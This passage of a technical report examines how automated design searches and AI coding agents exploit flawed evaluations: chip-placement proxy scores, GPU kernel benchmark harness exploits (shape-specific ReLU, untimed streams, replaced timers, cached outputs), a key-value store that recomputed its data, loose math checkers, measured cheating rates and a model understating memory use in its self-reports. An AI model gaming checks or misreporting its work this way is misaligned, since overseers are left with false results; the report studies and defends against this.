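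A program counted each policy's total and added lines and discarded any policy that broke the length limit. The search also lowered the scores of longer policies. Gupta and colleagues relied on the prompt and manual checks, rather than a program, to enforce the storage limit, because it is hard to work out from a simulator's code how much storage the real hardware would need.

The memory a cache policy's program uses can differ from the storage its hardware would need. Policy31 keeps a two-bit counter for each block in the cache. A 2-mebibyte cache with the usual 64-byte block size has 32,768 blocks, so the counters need 8 kibibytes of hardware storage. The policy's code packs four counters into each byte, so they take up the same amount of memory in the program. If a programmer instead stored each counter as an ordinary 32-bit integer, the program would use 128 kibibytes to describe the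 same hardware, and a checker that measured its memory would wrongly reject the policy. But a checker that ignored such differences could miss a table that grew without limit during the run.

By contrast, the length limit is easy to enforce but is only a proxy for simplicity and for whether hardware could implement the policy. One short line can require a division or a search through the whole cache, operations that are slow in hardware or need a lot of circuitry. Gupta and colleagues found that the limit made policies much easier to understand, but they still had to check by hand that hardware could implement them.

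A possible improvement is to make each policy declare its stored values through a special data type that records their width in bits and rejects values that don't fit. A program could then add up the widths, but it would also have to stop the policy from keeping anything in ordinary variables between calls. Otherwise the search could use those variables for storage that isn't counted.

### Scoring a layout before the wires exist

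Chip placement is the best-studied case of a layout score that omits what designers want. A chip contains large blocks called macros, mostly memories, and up to millions of small logic gates called standard cells. Engineers usually place the macros first. They care about the chip's power, performance and area, which they measure much later, after software has placed the cells, distributed the clock signal and routed every wire.

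The main measure of performance is *slack*, the time to spare when a signal reaches its destination. Negative slack means the signal is late. Worst negative slack is how late the latest signal is, and total negative slack is the sum of the lateness of all late signals.

Most placement programs instead minimise an estimate of wire length. For each set of connected points, called a net, they add the width and height of the smallest rectangle that contains the points. For points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 4), this half-perimeter is 3 + 4 = 7. The estimate is quick to calculate, but the total treats all nets alike, while the slowest path limits the clock speed. Suppose one layout has 100 nets of length 10, and another has 99 of length 9 and one of length 60. The second has a 5 per cent lower total (951 against 1,000) but may be much slower because of its longest net.

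Google's placement method adds two terms to penalise crowding:

proxy cost = wirelength + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion.

Density is the average fullness of the fullest tenth of the squares in a grid laid over the chip. Congestion is the average demand for wiring in the most crowded twentieth, after smoothing. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used these weights in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* and took each layout through a complete commercial design flow. These are their results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in a 45-nanometre technology.

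| Placement method | Proxy cost (lower is better) | Routed wire | Worst slack | Total negative slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | −230 ps | −3,013 ns |
| Google's method, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | −230 ps | −1,487 ns |
| Cadence's commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 m | −144 ps | −356 ns |
| Google's method, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 m | −205 ps | −1,203 ns |
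| RePlAce, an academic placer | 1.151 | 26.9 m | −191 ps | −868 ns |
| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 m | −97 ps | −322 ns |

Simulated annealing, which makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones, has the best proxy cost but the worst total slack, while the human expert has the worst proxy cost and the best slack. At a target clock period of 1.3 nanoseconds, the slack on each layout's slowest path implies that the human layout could run at about 716 megahertz and the annealed one at about 654.

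The two layouts have the same wirelength term, 0.054. The human layout scores worse on density and congestion, which add 0.579 and 0.630 to its proxy cost. Those terms are meant to predict whether the wires will fit. On the large designs, however, Cheng and colleagues found that human layouts with worse congestion scores still finished routing with no rule violations, or with about as many as the layouts from Google's method, so the score was penalising crowding that the router could handle.

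BlackParrot at 45 nanometres is an extreme example. In a 7-nanometre technology, the annealed layout of the same processor again had the best proxy cost, but it ranked third of six on total slack.

### How far each score predicts final timing

To test the proxy among good layouts, Cheng and colleagues took 30 placements of a smaller processor, Ariane, all with a proxy cost below 1.0. They used Kendall's rank correlation, τ, to compare the placements' ranking by proxy cost with their rankings after routing. If there are no ties, the proxy ranks a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs correctly. For routed wire length, τ was 0.40, so the proxy ranked about 70 per cent of pairs correctly. For worst slack, τ was 0.05, which gives about 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

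The correlation is lower among good layouts, which are the ones a search has to choose between. Noise in the reference also lowers it. Nine runs of Google's method on Ariane gave proxy costs between 0.934 and 0.965, while total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds. No score could predict timing precisely when small differences between layouts have effects that large.

When Cheng and colleagues improved their simulated annealing search, the proxy cost fell on two of three 45-nanometre designs, by as much as 26 per cent. Routed wire length and power improved on all three designs, but total slack improved on only one.

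Others have found the same weakness in plain wirelength. ChiPBench, a 2024 benchmark, ran six AI placement methods on 20 circuits through an open-source design flow. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) recounts that the correlation between macro wirelength and worst slack was only −0.08, and that all six methods gave worse power, performance and area than the flow's own placer. That placer follows the circuit's structure as well as minimising wirelength.

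Chen and Han then measured when in the flow a prediction becomes useful. They made 20 placements of each of ten circuits, ran all 200 through the full flow, and compared the placements' ranking by timing at each stage with their final ranking.

| Where the evaluation stops | Average rank correlation with final worst slack | Range over ten circuits | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wirelength estimate | −0.03 | −0.21 to 0.14 | Under a minute |
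| Timing estimate before the clock network | 0.05 | −0.14 to 0.22 | 5 minutes |
| After building the clock network | 0.38 | −0.31 to 0.83 | 8 minutes |
| After global routing | 0.86 | 0.78 to 0.94 | 12 minutes |
| After detailed routing | 1 (the reference) | – | 3.7 hours |

Global routing decides roughly which regions each wire passes through, and detailed routing fixes its exact path. Stopping after global routing takes about a twentieth of the time and preserves most of the ranking of placements by timing. These figures come from 200 placements made by one placer with different settings, so they may not hold for layouts from an unrestricted search.

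Timing estimates made before the clock network exists ranked these layouts no better than a sum of rectangles did, despite being much more sophisticated. Chen and Han trained a surrogate on results from after global routing and got a τ of 0.31, compared with 0.13 when they trained it on the earlier estimates. Although 0.31 is modest, placement guided by this surrogate improved worst slack by 22 per cent and total slack by 51 per cent over the flow's own placer on five circuits that were not in the surrogate's training data.

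A wirelength estimate can fail to predict even the final wire length. In *EGGPlacer* (2026), the estimated length of the wires between macros had a rank correlation of −0.47 with final routed length, so layouts that looked shorter tended to need more wire. Tightly packed macros may force the wires between standard cells to go around them, though the study does not establish this as the cause. An estimate made after a standard program had placed the cells did better, with correlations within individual circuits averaging 0.52. *EGGPlacer* also warns against pooling different circuits. Large circuits have more wire than small ones by any measure, so the pooled correlation can be high even if the estimate ranks the layouts of every circuit wrongly.

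*See it to Place it* (2026), which optimises wirelength with a vision-language model, points out that many academic benchmarks lack the technology files needed to calculate timing and power. Researchers using these benchmarks can't run the reference evaluation, which helps explain why wirelength is popular despite predicting so little. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) lists other things wirelength omits, such as power delivery and the clear space around each macro, and tries to learn a better score from experts' layouts.

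The 2026 contest ranked its entries by proxy cost and sent the best seven through routing. To save time, the proxy cost treats groups of standard cells as blocks, called soft macros. An entry could have lowered its density by resizing these blocks, but the organisers banned this because the size of a soft macro is "a proxy-only concept" that has no meaning in the later flow.

Archgen's GPU search scored 11.7 million candidate moves and accepted about 2 per cent of them. Its final proxy cost was 0.951, 35 per cent below RePlAce's. Venkat says moving soft macros was particularly useful for relieving congestion late in the search. These moves were legal, but they may not help the finished chip, because a full flow normally places the standard cells afresh. Cheng and colleagues' flow, for example, discards their earlier positions before it starts. Venkat reports no results after routing, so the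 account does not show how much of the 35 per cent reduction remains after routing.

### The AlphaChip dispute

A 2021 *Nature* paper by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google made the proxy cost well known. Their system, later named AlphaChip, uses reinforcement learning to place macros one at a time and receives the negative of the proxy cost as its reward. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They tested it on five blocks of Google's own AI chips after training it on 20 others, and Google did not release those designs.

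In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tested Google's reinforcement learning method on public designs, after reconstructing parts of it that Google had not released as source code (*Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*). Human experts and simulated annealing did better in most cases. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), the chip design researcher Igor Markov combined this study with an unpublished one from inside Google and argued that Google's *Nature* paper had withheld critical steps and most of the inputs needed to reproduce it.

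Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that Cheng and colleagues had not pre-trained the system, had used a twentieth of the computers for gathering experience and half the GPUs, had stopped training too early and had tested on outdated technologies. They also said they had given the committee that reviewed the internal study one-line scripts that made their method do much better than the study reported and beat its simulated annealing. They accused Markov of not disclosing that he was one of the study's authors.

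These objections were reasonable, and the updated assessment (current version late 2025) addresses most of them. Cheng and colleagues used the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, trained it for twice as long as recommended, collected experience with 256 parallel jobs and added 7-nanometre designs. Google used twice as many jobs, but Cheng and colleagues cite Google's engineers as saying that this affects speed rather than quality.

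The pre-trained model beat simulated annealing on total slack in six of nine cases, but did worse on routed wire length in seven and on proxy cost in six. Human experts did better than the model in five of six cases on the larger designs. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, the model used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for simulated annealing and fewer than 3 for Cadence's placer. Cadence's placer also produced the shortest wiring in eight of the nine cases.

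Simulated annealing beat reinforcement learning on the score that both methods were optimising, but it often lost on timing, as measured by slack, which the score barely predicts. The usual summary that simulated annealing won leaves out the timing results. Neither result is much evidence of how well reinforcement learning would place macros if its reward predicted timing well.

Google's main remaining argument is that it uses AlphaChip. Data Center Dynamics' *Google DeepMind publishes paper refuting criticism of AI chip design platform AlphaChip* lists Google's AI chips and Axion processors among the products it has been used for. This shows that AlphaChip can produce layouts good enough to manufacture, but not that they are better than a commercial placer's, since Google has not published that comparison on designs others can test. The placement researcher Patrick Madden told Communications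 of the ACM that Google could settle the matter by running the public benchmarks itself.

It had not done so by 2026, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaChip (controversy)*, and no peer-reviewed paper had independently reproduced the claimed results. *Nature* has not retracted the paper. Its editors attached a warning in September 2023, then removed it a year later and published an addendum with more details of the method. Kahng retracted the commentary he had written to accompany the paper. Markov's article now carries a notice that its publisher is investigating its content and disclosures. Google dismissed Satrajit Chatterjee, who co-wrote the internal study, in 2022. He sued the company, and a court allowed his claim of retaliation to proceed. The *Nature* paper's lead authors reject the accusations of fraud.

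These findings suggest that a low proxy cost was poor evidence of a fast chip, whichever method achieved it. They do not show that AlphaChip exploited its proxy the way Policy12 exploited ChampSim.

### What each stage can reject

Part of the disagreement was about the design stage at which to measure results. The *Nature* paper reported results after global routing, while Cheng and colleagues reported theirs after detailed routing and a final round of optimisation. Chen and Han's figures suggest that this difference would seldom reverse a clear result on timing. Measuring at placement could easily reverse one. Architecture 2.0 sets out what an engineer can conclude at each stage.

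| Stage | What it can reject | What it cannot prove by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Code that cannot become gates, impossible constraints, obvious failures of area or timing | That the wires will fit, or the final timing, power and voltage drop |
| Floorplanning and placement | Layouts with severe congestion or timing problems | Final timing and power, manufacturability, benefit on real workloads |
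| Clock, routing and power | Designs whose physical effects contradict earlier estimates | That the design works correctly and covers the intended workloads |
| Signoff, the final check before manufacture | Claims without evidence, unacceptable exceptions to the rules | That the result holds for other workloads, processes or tool versions |

Failing an early stage is usually enough to reject a design, since better routing won't fix constraints that are impossible to meet at synthesis. Passing is much weaker evidence that the design is good. A search should therefore use the early stages to discard candidates and leave the choice between good ones to a stage that can rank them.

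Even signoff depends on people's decisions, because engineers can waive a violation that they believe is harmless. In Cheng and colleagues' 7-nanometre version of MemPool, a large multi-core design, every layout had some spacing violations, but fewer than 200. They came from a few connection points that the technology files had wrongly covered, so they couldn't show which layout was better. An engineer could reasonably waive them, but the waiver should identify them by location and cause. A general allowance of 200 violations would also let through any real ones that a search introduced, as long as the total stayed within that limit.

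## Checking the test code when candidates run on real machines

A search for faster software often doesn't need a simulator or a cost model, because running a candidate on the real machine takes only milliseconds. The measured time then includes every delay that a model might have left out. But a program called the *evaluation harness* still has to supply the inputs, time the run, check the output and clean up before the next candidate, and bugs in it can produce speed-ups that aren't real.

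Most of the evidence comes from GPU kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on graphics processors. The usual test is KernelBench, which Stanford researchers released in 2025. Each of its 250 problems is a calculation written in PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI. A candidate kernel must give the same answers as PyTorch in less time.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness for these problems. It compiles the kernel, runs it on test inputs and compares the output with PyTorch's, allowing differences of about one part in a thousand. It runs the kernel three more times to warm up the GPU, then measures the average time of ten further runs. Finally it clears the GPU's memory. The score is PyTorch's time divided by the kernel's.

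### How each part can give false credit

Test inputs can be too regular to expose an incorrect kernel. KernelBench drew its test inputs from between 0 and 1, and one of its problems asks for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned its input unchanged if the input had the same dimensions as the test's, and computed ReLU otherwise. No test number was negative, so the output was correct, and the harness recorded a 374-fold speed-up.

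The correctness test can pass a kernel that has computed nothing. If the harness computes the right answer first and then frees the memory holding it, the GPU may assign the same memory to the kernel's output. A kernel that writes nothing there then appears to return the right answer. Filling the memory with junk before each run prevents this.

Kernels can also exploit the timer. A GPU takes its work from queues called streams. A typical timer puts one marker in the main stream before the kernel and another after it. If the kernel sends its real work to a second stream, the GPU reaches the second marker almost at once. Work that takes 2 milliseconds might then be timed at 0.02 milliseconds, an apparent hundredfold speed-up, and it may well finish before the harness reads the output. The harness should wait for every stream to empty before it stops the timer. If the kernel's code runs in the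 same process as the timing function, it can also replace that function with one that returns a smaller number.

An incomplete reset lets a kernel reuse earlier results. If the harness checks the answer once and then times ten runs on the same input, the kernel can save the answer during the check and return it in every timed run. The remedy is to use a new input for each timed run and check those outputs too. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that caching is ordinary optimisation, but reusing outputs from the warm-up can invalidate a timing test.

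All of these happen in practice. The checks in *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later kernel benchmark, rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5 per cent of the total.

| Exploit | What the kernel does | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower precision | Calculates with shorter numbers, such as 16-bit ones, and converts the result to 32 bits | 6.4% |
| Replaced timer | Overrides the function that reports the elapsed time | 3.3% |
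| Untimed stream | Does its work in a stream that the timer ignores | 2.5% |
| Cached output | Saves the answer during the check and returns it during timing | 1.6% |
| Others | For example, gives a correct answer only once | 0.7% |

The most common item, using 16-bit calculation, is also the most debatable. The calculation is faster and its answer passed the test, so the fault is that the tolerance was looser than the task required. If a customer can accept 16-bit accuracy, the speedup is real. The task description should state the required precision, and the tolerance should be tight enough to enforce it.

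Timings contain errors even when a kernel doesn't exploit the timing code, partly because a GPU's clock speed changes with its temperature and power. If timings vary by 2 per cent and a search times five equally fast kernels once each, the one with the shortest time will appear about 2.3 per cent faster than it is, on average. Timing that kernel again removes this bias, but it doesn't help if the kernel exploits the timing code, because the second timing will be wrong in the same way.

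### Sakana's hundredfold speed-ups

In February 2025 the start-up Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to turn PyTorch code into kernels. (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming GPUs.) The company claimed the system could improve performance by 10 to 100 times (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

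Outsiders ran the kernels within days. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle mistake in Sakana's code. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, also credits an outside reader with finding the exploit. Sakana confirmed that its system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. According to the copy of its statement in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025), the company strengthened its harness, apologised and promised a revised paper.

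Readers could catch the mistake quickly because Sakana had published the kernels. A simple calculation can also catch some errors of this kind before publication. If a correct kernel has to read and write 4 gigabytes in total, and the GPU's memory can move 4,000 gigabytes a second, the kernel needs at least a millisecond. A shorter time means the measurement is wrong or the kernel skipped some of the work.

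A kernel can occasionally skip work legitimately. Zhang and colleagues found three KernelBench problems whose answer is zero for every input, and they left these problems out of their tests. A kernel that returns zeros without reading the input solves them correctly, so the minimum work expected of a kernel has to be based on the task rather than on PyTorch's implementation.

### How much of the reported speed-up was real

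Several groups have audited KernelBench since then. Zhang and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Yuxuan Zhu and others used new test cases to show that the benchmark overstated correctness by 31 per cent on its easiest level. Sakana's researchers published a tougher test suite, and KernelBench's own developers released a version with larger problems and more varied random inputs.

None of these changes would necessarily catch the ReLU kernel. It does the proper calculation for any input whose dimensions differ from the test's, so it passes a test with new dimensions. Zhang and colleagues kept the dimensions the same, because human programmers normally specialise kernels for one size, and changed the numbers instead. They ran each kernel on the original inputs, on the same inputs multiplied by 3 and by 0.01, and on their negatives. These tests caught most of the failures.

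They also corrected PyTorch's side of the comparison. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a mode called TF32, which rounds numbers to 19 bits before multiplying them and can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast. Programmers can switch it on with one line of code, but KernelBench had left it off. A kernel that merely called Nvidia's library with TF32 on could therefore appear to beat PyTorch easily.

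With both corrections, the average speed-up of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so on average they were slower than PyTorch. The best of the other six models reached 0.80. On the middle difficulty level, the fairer baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the new inputs then cut it only slightly further, to 0.85. On the easiest level, which has more simple functions like ReLU, the new inputs cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the fairer baseline then cut it to 0.90.

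So most of the false gain came from an unfair comparison rather than test-specific shortcuts. The new inputs affected 14 per cent of the problems, but this isn't a rate of cheating, because the inputs also catch ordinary bugs such as numeric overflow. Krentsel and colleagues cite a similar result for SWE-bench Verified, a test of bug-fixing, where 7.8 per cent of accepted fixes failed the developers' own tests.

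The effect of a false result also depends on how the benchmark averages its scores. The speed-ups above are geometric means, which limit the effect of extreme values. If 100 kernels all have a true speed-up of 1 but one is wrongly measured at 374, the geometric mean rises to 1.06 (374^(1/100)) and the arithmetic mean to 4.73.

Zhang and colleagues gave models from early 2026 five attempts per problem and no feedback, so their figures don't show what a newer model could achieve in a long search. Even so, some gains were real. With BF16, a 16-bit format for which PyTorch already uses the GPU's fast circuits, GPT-5.5's kernels were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch on the middle level.

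Two language models then read the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after both corrections. Both flagged the same six as suspicious, and the researchers judged four of those to be exploits. The harness had missed these four, along with any exploits that both models overlooked.

Newer benchmarks are designed to prevent kernels from accessing the scoring code. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs each kernel inside a complete AI framework and keeps the timer and the accuracy test in separate processes. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, gives credit for speed only if the harness can observe the submitted kernel running on the chip. This prevents a candidate from getting credit for work done by an existing library.

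### The store that recomputed its data

A harness can work exactly as planned and still reward the wrong program. The clearest case is the key-value store that didn't store its values, which Krentsel and colleagues described in September 2026. The episode comes from an earlier paper by many of the same researchers, *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026). That paper describes Jitskit, a set of AI agents that write a complete store for one particular machine and workload.

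After about 12 rounds without progress, Jitskit produced a sixfold jump in throughput. The jump surprised a human reviewer, who read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The workload came from YCSB, a standard benchmark that calculates each value from its key and a small seed. The store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key.

This helped because memory is much faster than disk. Liu and colleagues' usual workload had 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 gigabytes. The seeds take up only 4 gigabytes, so they could fit in memory, but the values could not. Every returned byte matched what the harness had written, so a stricter comparison of the output would have made no difference.

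Liu and colleagues recommend adding hidden randomness to the values in each run so that no program can work them out. They also suggest restarting the store and putting it under memory pressure to check that it holds the data.

Another Jitskit store exploited the keys in a recorded workload from Meta. The keys were whole numbers with few gaps, and the store used part of each number directly as a position in memory. This is faster than using a hash function, which spreads arbitrary keys across the available space, but most real collections of keys would collide and the store would return wrong data. Shuffling the keys differently in each run exposes the fault. If the finished product will have such keys, however, the shortcut is a sensible optimisation rather than a cheat, and Liu and colleagues would write that property into the specification.

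Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was also run on the same tasks without Jitskit's extra checks. In one test, its store postponed part of its work until the validation phase, when the timer was off. In another, it cut values short to fit a fixed space. Every few rounds, Jitskit uses a separate agent to look for such tricks and write new tests against them. With these tests in place, Jitskit's stores beat the best existing system on all 18 specifications by up to 4.6 times, a smaller gain than the false one.

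A sudden jump in a benchmark score also alerted the AI company Poolside to a problem. Adams, Patankar and Martin report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that one of their models improved by 20 per cent over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, while its other scores showed no such rise. The model had exploited the projects' edit history, which was still on the test machines.

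### AlphaEvolve and approximate mathematics

Checking a mathematical construction requires no timer, and a correct construction is correct on any machine, but the checker can still be wrong. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran AlphaEvolve, the system behind ArchAgent's cache policies, on 67 problems and noticed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause they name is a checker that tests a condition, such as positivity, at a limited number of points when the condition should hold everywhere.

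Take a problem that requires a function to be positive for every x between 0 and 1, and a checker that tests x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = cos(20πx) − 0.9

equals 0.1 at all eleven points and passes. Halfway between them it equals −1.9. Adding more points catches this function, but a search can find another that dips between the new points.

A sound check also bounds how quickly the function can fall between test points. If its slope is never steeper than L and the test points are a distance h apart, the function can't drop more than Lh/2 below the nearest tested value. Here L is 20π and h is 0.1, so the checker should require a value of at least π, or about 3.14, at each point. The function above fails this check. A legitimate function may fail too, and then needs a finer grid.

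Numerical tolerances create a smaller loophole of the same kind. Computers usually store decimals approximately, so a checker may allow tiny violations. Suppose the task is to fit the largest possible equal circles into a box, and the checker ignores overlaps below one millionth. If two centres are 0.2 apart, the largest valid radius is 0.1, but a candidate with a radius of 0.1000004 would pass. If the previous record was 0.1, the whole improvement comes from the tolerance.

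Exact arithmetic removes it. The checker treats the coordinates and the radius r as fractions and tests

(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)² ≥ 4r²,

which needs no square root and no rounding. The left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.04000032, so the claim fails and the record stands. An even simpler protection is to let the candidate supply only the centres. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes a harness of this type, which calculates the radius itself.

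Some of Georgiev and colleagues' problems involve finite sets, whose points a computer can count exactly. In one problem, they looked for small sets of points that contain a line in every direction. An AI system derived a formula for the size of the three-dimensional sets AlphaEvolve found, and the researchers compared it with the true counts for several cases. Another system produced a proof that a computer could check. In four dimensions there was no exact formula to compare, so they checked the proof by hand.

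### How often current models cheat

Published cheating rates range from under 1 per cent to 100 per cent, largely because they count different things.

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon is at 8.0 per cent and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen is at 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate is 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

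Gray Swan counts other behaviour besides scoring faults. Faisal lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one example, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a file another team was using. With 25 scenarios, a model that always cheats in one and never in the others scores 4 per cent, so a difference of one or two percentage points between models means little.

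Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, use a much narrower measure, the share of runs in which the agent opened files containing the reference solution and the tests. They added a folder of these files to 89 programming tasks and used software to record whether the agent opened them. The table gives the results under three of their five instructions.

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
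|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because their software misses any exploit that doesn't involve the planted files. But the figures also include runs that many people wouldn't call cheating. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, reported this in its final message and offered to redo the task without them.

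The same models cheated at very different rates on other tests. Roth and colleagues ran four of them, all except Gemini, on ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by breaking the specification, and found cheating rates of 78 to 100 per cent. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the rates were 2 per cent or less. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench, so the models' ranking also depends on the test.

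The same cheating behaviour can produce different rates depending on the denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity problems. The models passed 41.5 per cent of their attempts, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Cheating therefore accounts for 37.1 per cent of passes, or 15.4 per cent of attempts. Earlier audits of the same benchmark, which used other models and detection methods, found cheating in 0.3 per cent of logs and 3.4 per cent of successful runs. The 0.3 per cent figure is from the US standards agency NIST, which cautions that its cheating figures show what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

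Some of the cases these studies count are harmless from an engineer's point of view. Shao and colleagues include a run in which an agent had to design an efficient sorting circuit and submitted the best published one. This is little evidence that the agent can invent a circuit, but the circuit works, and a company that needed one could use it.

A team planning a search will find it more useful to know how many of its own tasks have an exploit at all. As with a simulator, the team can look for exploits before the real search begins by telling a strong model to get the highest score it can, then reading the code that scores best. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) gives such a prompt for KernelBench. It instructs the model to get the lowest measured time "by any means necessary", as long as the harness still reports that the kernel compiled and gave correct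 answers, and to think about the full pipeline as well as the kernel.

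## Limiting what the search can gain from errors

A team that has found an exploit can fix the evaluation or forbid the exploit. If nobody has found the error yet, the team can only limit how much the search gains from it, which usually takes extra computing time or gives up some real improvement. Several of the usual measures don't help against a bug like the one that made Policy12 look fast.

### After a loophole turns up

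After engineers repair a simulator, they also have to retest every design the search has stored, because the old scores may depend on the error. If they restored ChampSim's missing assertion and let ArchAgent continue without retesting, Policy12 would stay in the database of earlier policies with its inflated score, and the language models would keep receiving its code as an example of success.

How long it takes to recheck earlier designs depends on the repair. If the repair only adds a check that stops a bad run, designs that pass keep their old scores, and a fairly short run of each design will find most of those that fail. If the repair changes how the simulator calculates time, every score is out of date. Rerunning 1,000 policies on 19 benchmarks at an hour each would take 19,000 machine-hours, or about four days on 200 machines. Rescoring only the top 50 is much quicker, but that ranking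 came from the faulty simulator, so it may leave out better policies.

Descendants of the exploit are harder to deal with because some will have lost it and will pass the new check, but still have settings that the search chose while the exploit was there. For example, a policy that never stores writes has room to keep other data for longer, and the same settings may work badly once writes take up space again. Deleting every descendant removes these settings, but also any good ideas. A reasonable compromise is to restore a copy of the database from before the exploit appeared, then add the descendants that pass, with new scores, as ordinary candidates. This requires the search to have saved copies and recorded each design's parents.

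A language model can also pass on an exploit in its notes or instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), a program called GEPA rewrote a model's instructions to raise a flawed score, and some of the new text described the exploits. A second model deleted those passages and kept the rest, which lowered the flawed score and raised the true one without a new search. The setup encouraged hacking, which may have made the passages easier to find. A surrogate has no text to edit, so engineers have to remove the false scores from its training data and train it again.

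### Penalties and hard limits

If engineers can't repair the evaluation, they can penalize the exploit. The penalty works only if it is larger than the gain from the exploit. If an exploit adds 20 points and the penalty is 5, the search still gains 15 points by using it.

Osei tested penalties on the cleaning robot that hid dirt under rugs. Covering a patch of dirt raised the sensor's count by 1, so Osei subtracted 2 points each time the robot did it, and another 2 if it ended a run with dirt still in hand. The retrained robot used no rugs and delivered two of the four patches to the bin, up from none. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the penalties were not solely responsible for the improvement. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's performance fell back towards its original level. The successful robot still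 finished with one piece of dirt in hand, which the second penalty was meant to prevent.

A hard limit can give a guarantee. In Osei's grid, every increase in the sensor's count comes from a delivery or from one of the two penalised acts, so

dirt delivered = increase in the sensor's count − penalised acts.

If the program ends a run before it exceeds K penalised acts, the amount delivered is at least the sensor's increase minus K. Osei proved this but did not train a robot under such a limit. The proof also requires a complete list of the ways the sensor can mislead. Osei could supply that list only because the grid was built for the purpose, and nobody has one for ChampSim.

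Penalties suit properties that get worse gradually, such as code length or chip area. Data loss needs a hard limit, because no gain in speed makes up for it. But a hard limit doesn't measure how close a rejected design came to passing, so a search that starts among invalid designs may make little progress.

### Instructions in the prompt and checks in the code

When a language model runs the search, the quickest measure is to tell it not to cheat. Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how well this works on three data-prediction tasks. Each task has a shortcut that raises the score on a public test but fails on hidden data. In one task, every row belongs to a user or device that adds its own fixed amount to the answer. The same users or devices appear in the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up their amounts. The hidden test has new ones, whose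 amounts the agent cannot look up.

Seven agents took the shortcuts in 60.2 per cent of runs when the prompt gave no warning. Warning them against leaked data, duplicates and overlapping users reduced this to 54.0 per cent. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 percentage points, which accounted for most of the reduction, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8. In a further test, asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made little difference (56.3 per cent with the request, 55.6 without).

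These results look much worse than those of Roth and colleagues, whose ban on opening one folder stopped three of five models completely. Six of the seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in at least 88 per cent of the runs in which they cheated, so failure to recognise it does not explain the difference. The difference may arise because a named folder leaves less room for interpretation than a rule about valid methods, and because Roth and colleagues tested newer models. An enforced check would not rely on agents obeying a rule. The people preparing the data can remove this shortcut by putting each user's rows entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data.

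The model's own report of its compliance is not a reliable check. *Vulcan* (2025) describes a search for rules that decide what a software cache should discard. Some rules keep extra information about each stored object, which takes up memory, and the model had to state how much. It understated the amount in all 50 rules it wrote. The evaluator still recorded improvements of 3 to 5.1 per cent over discarding the oldest object first.

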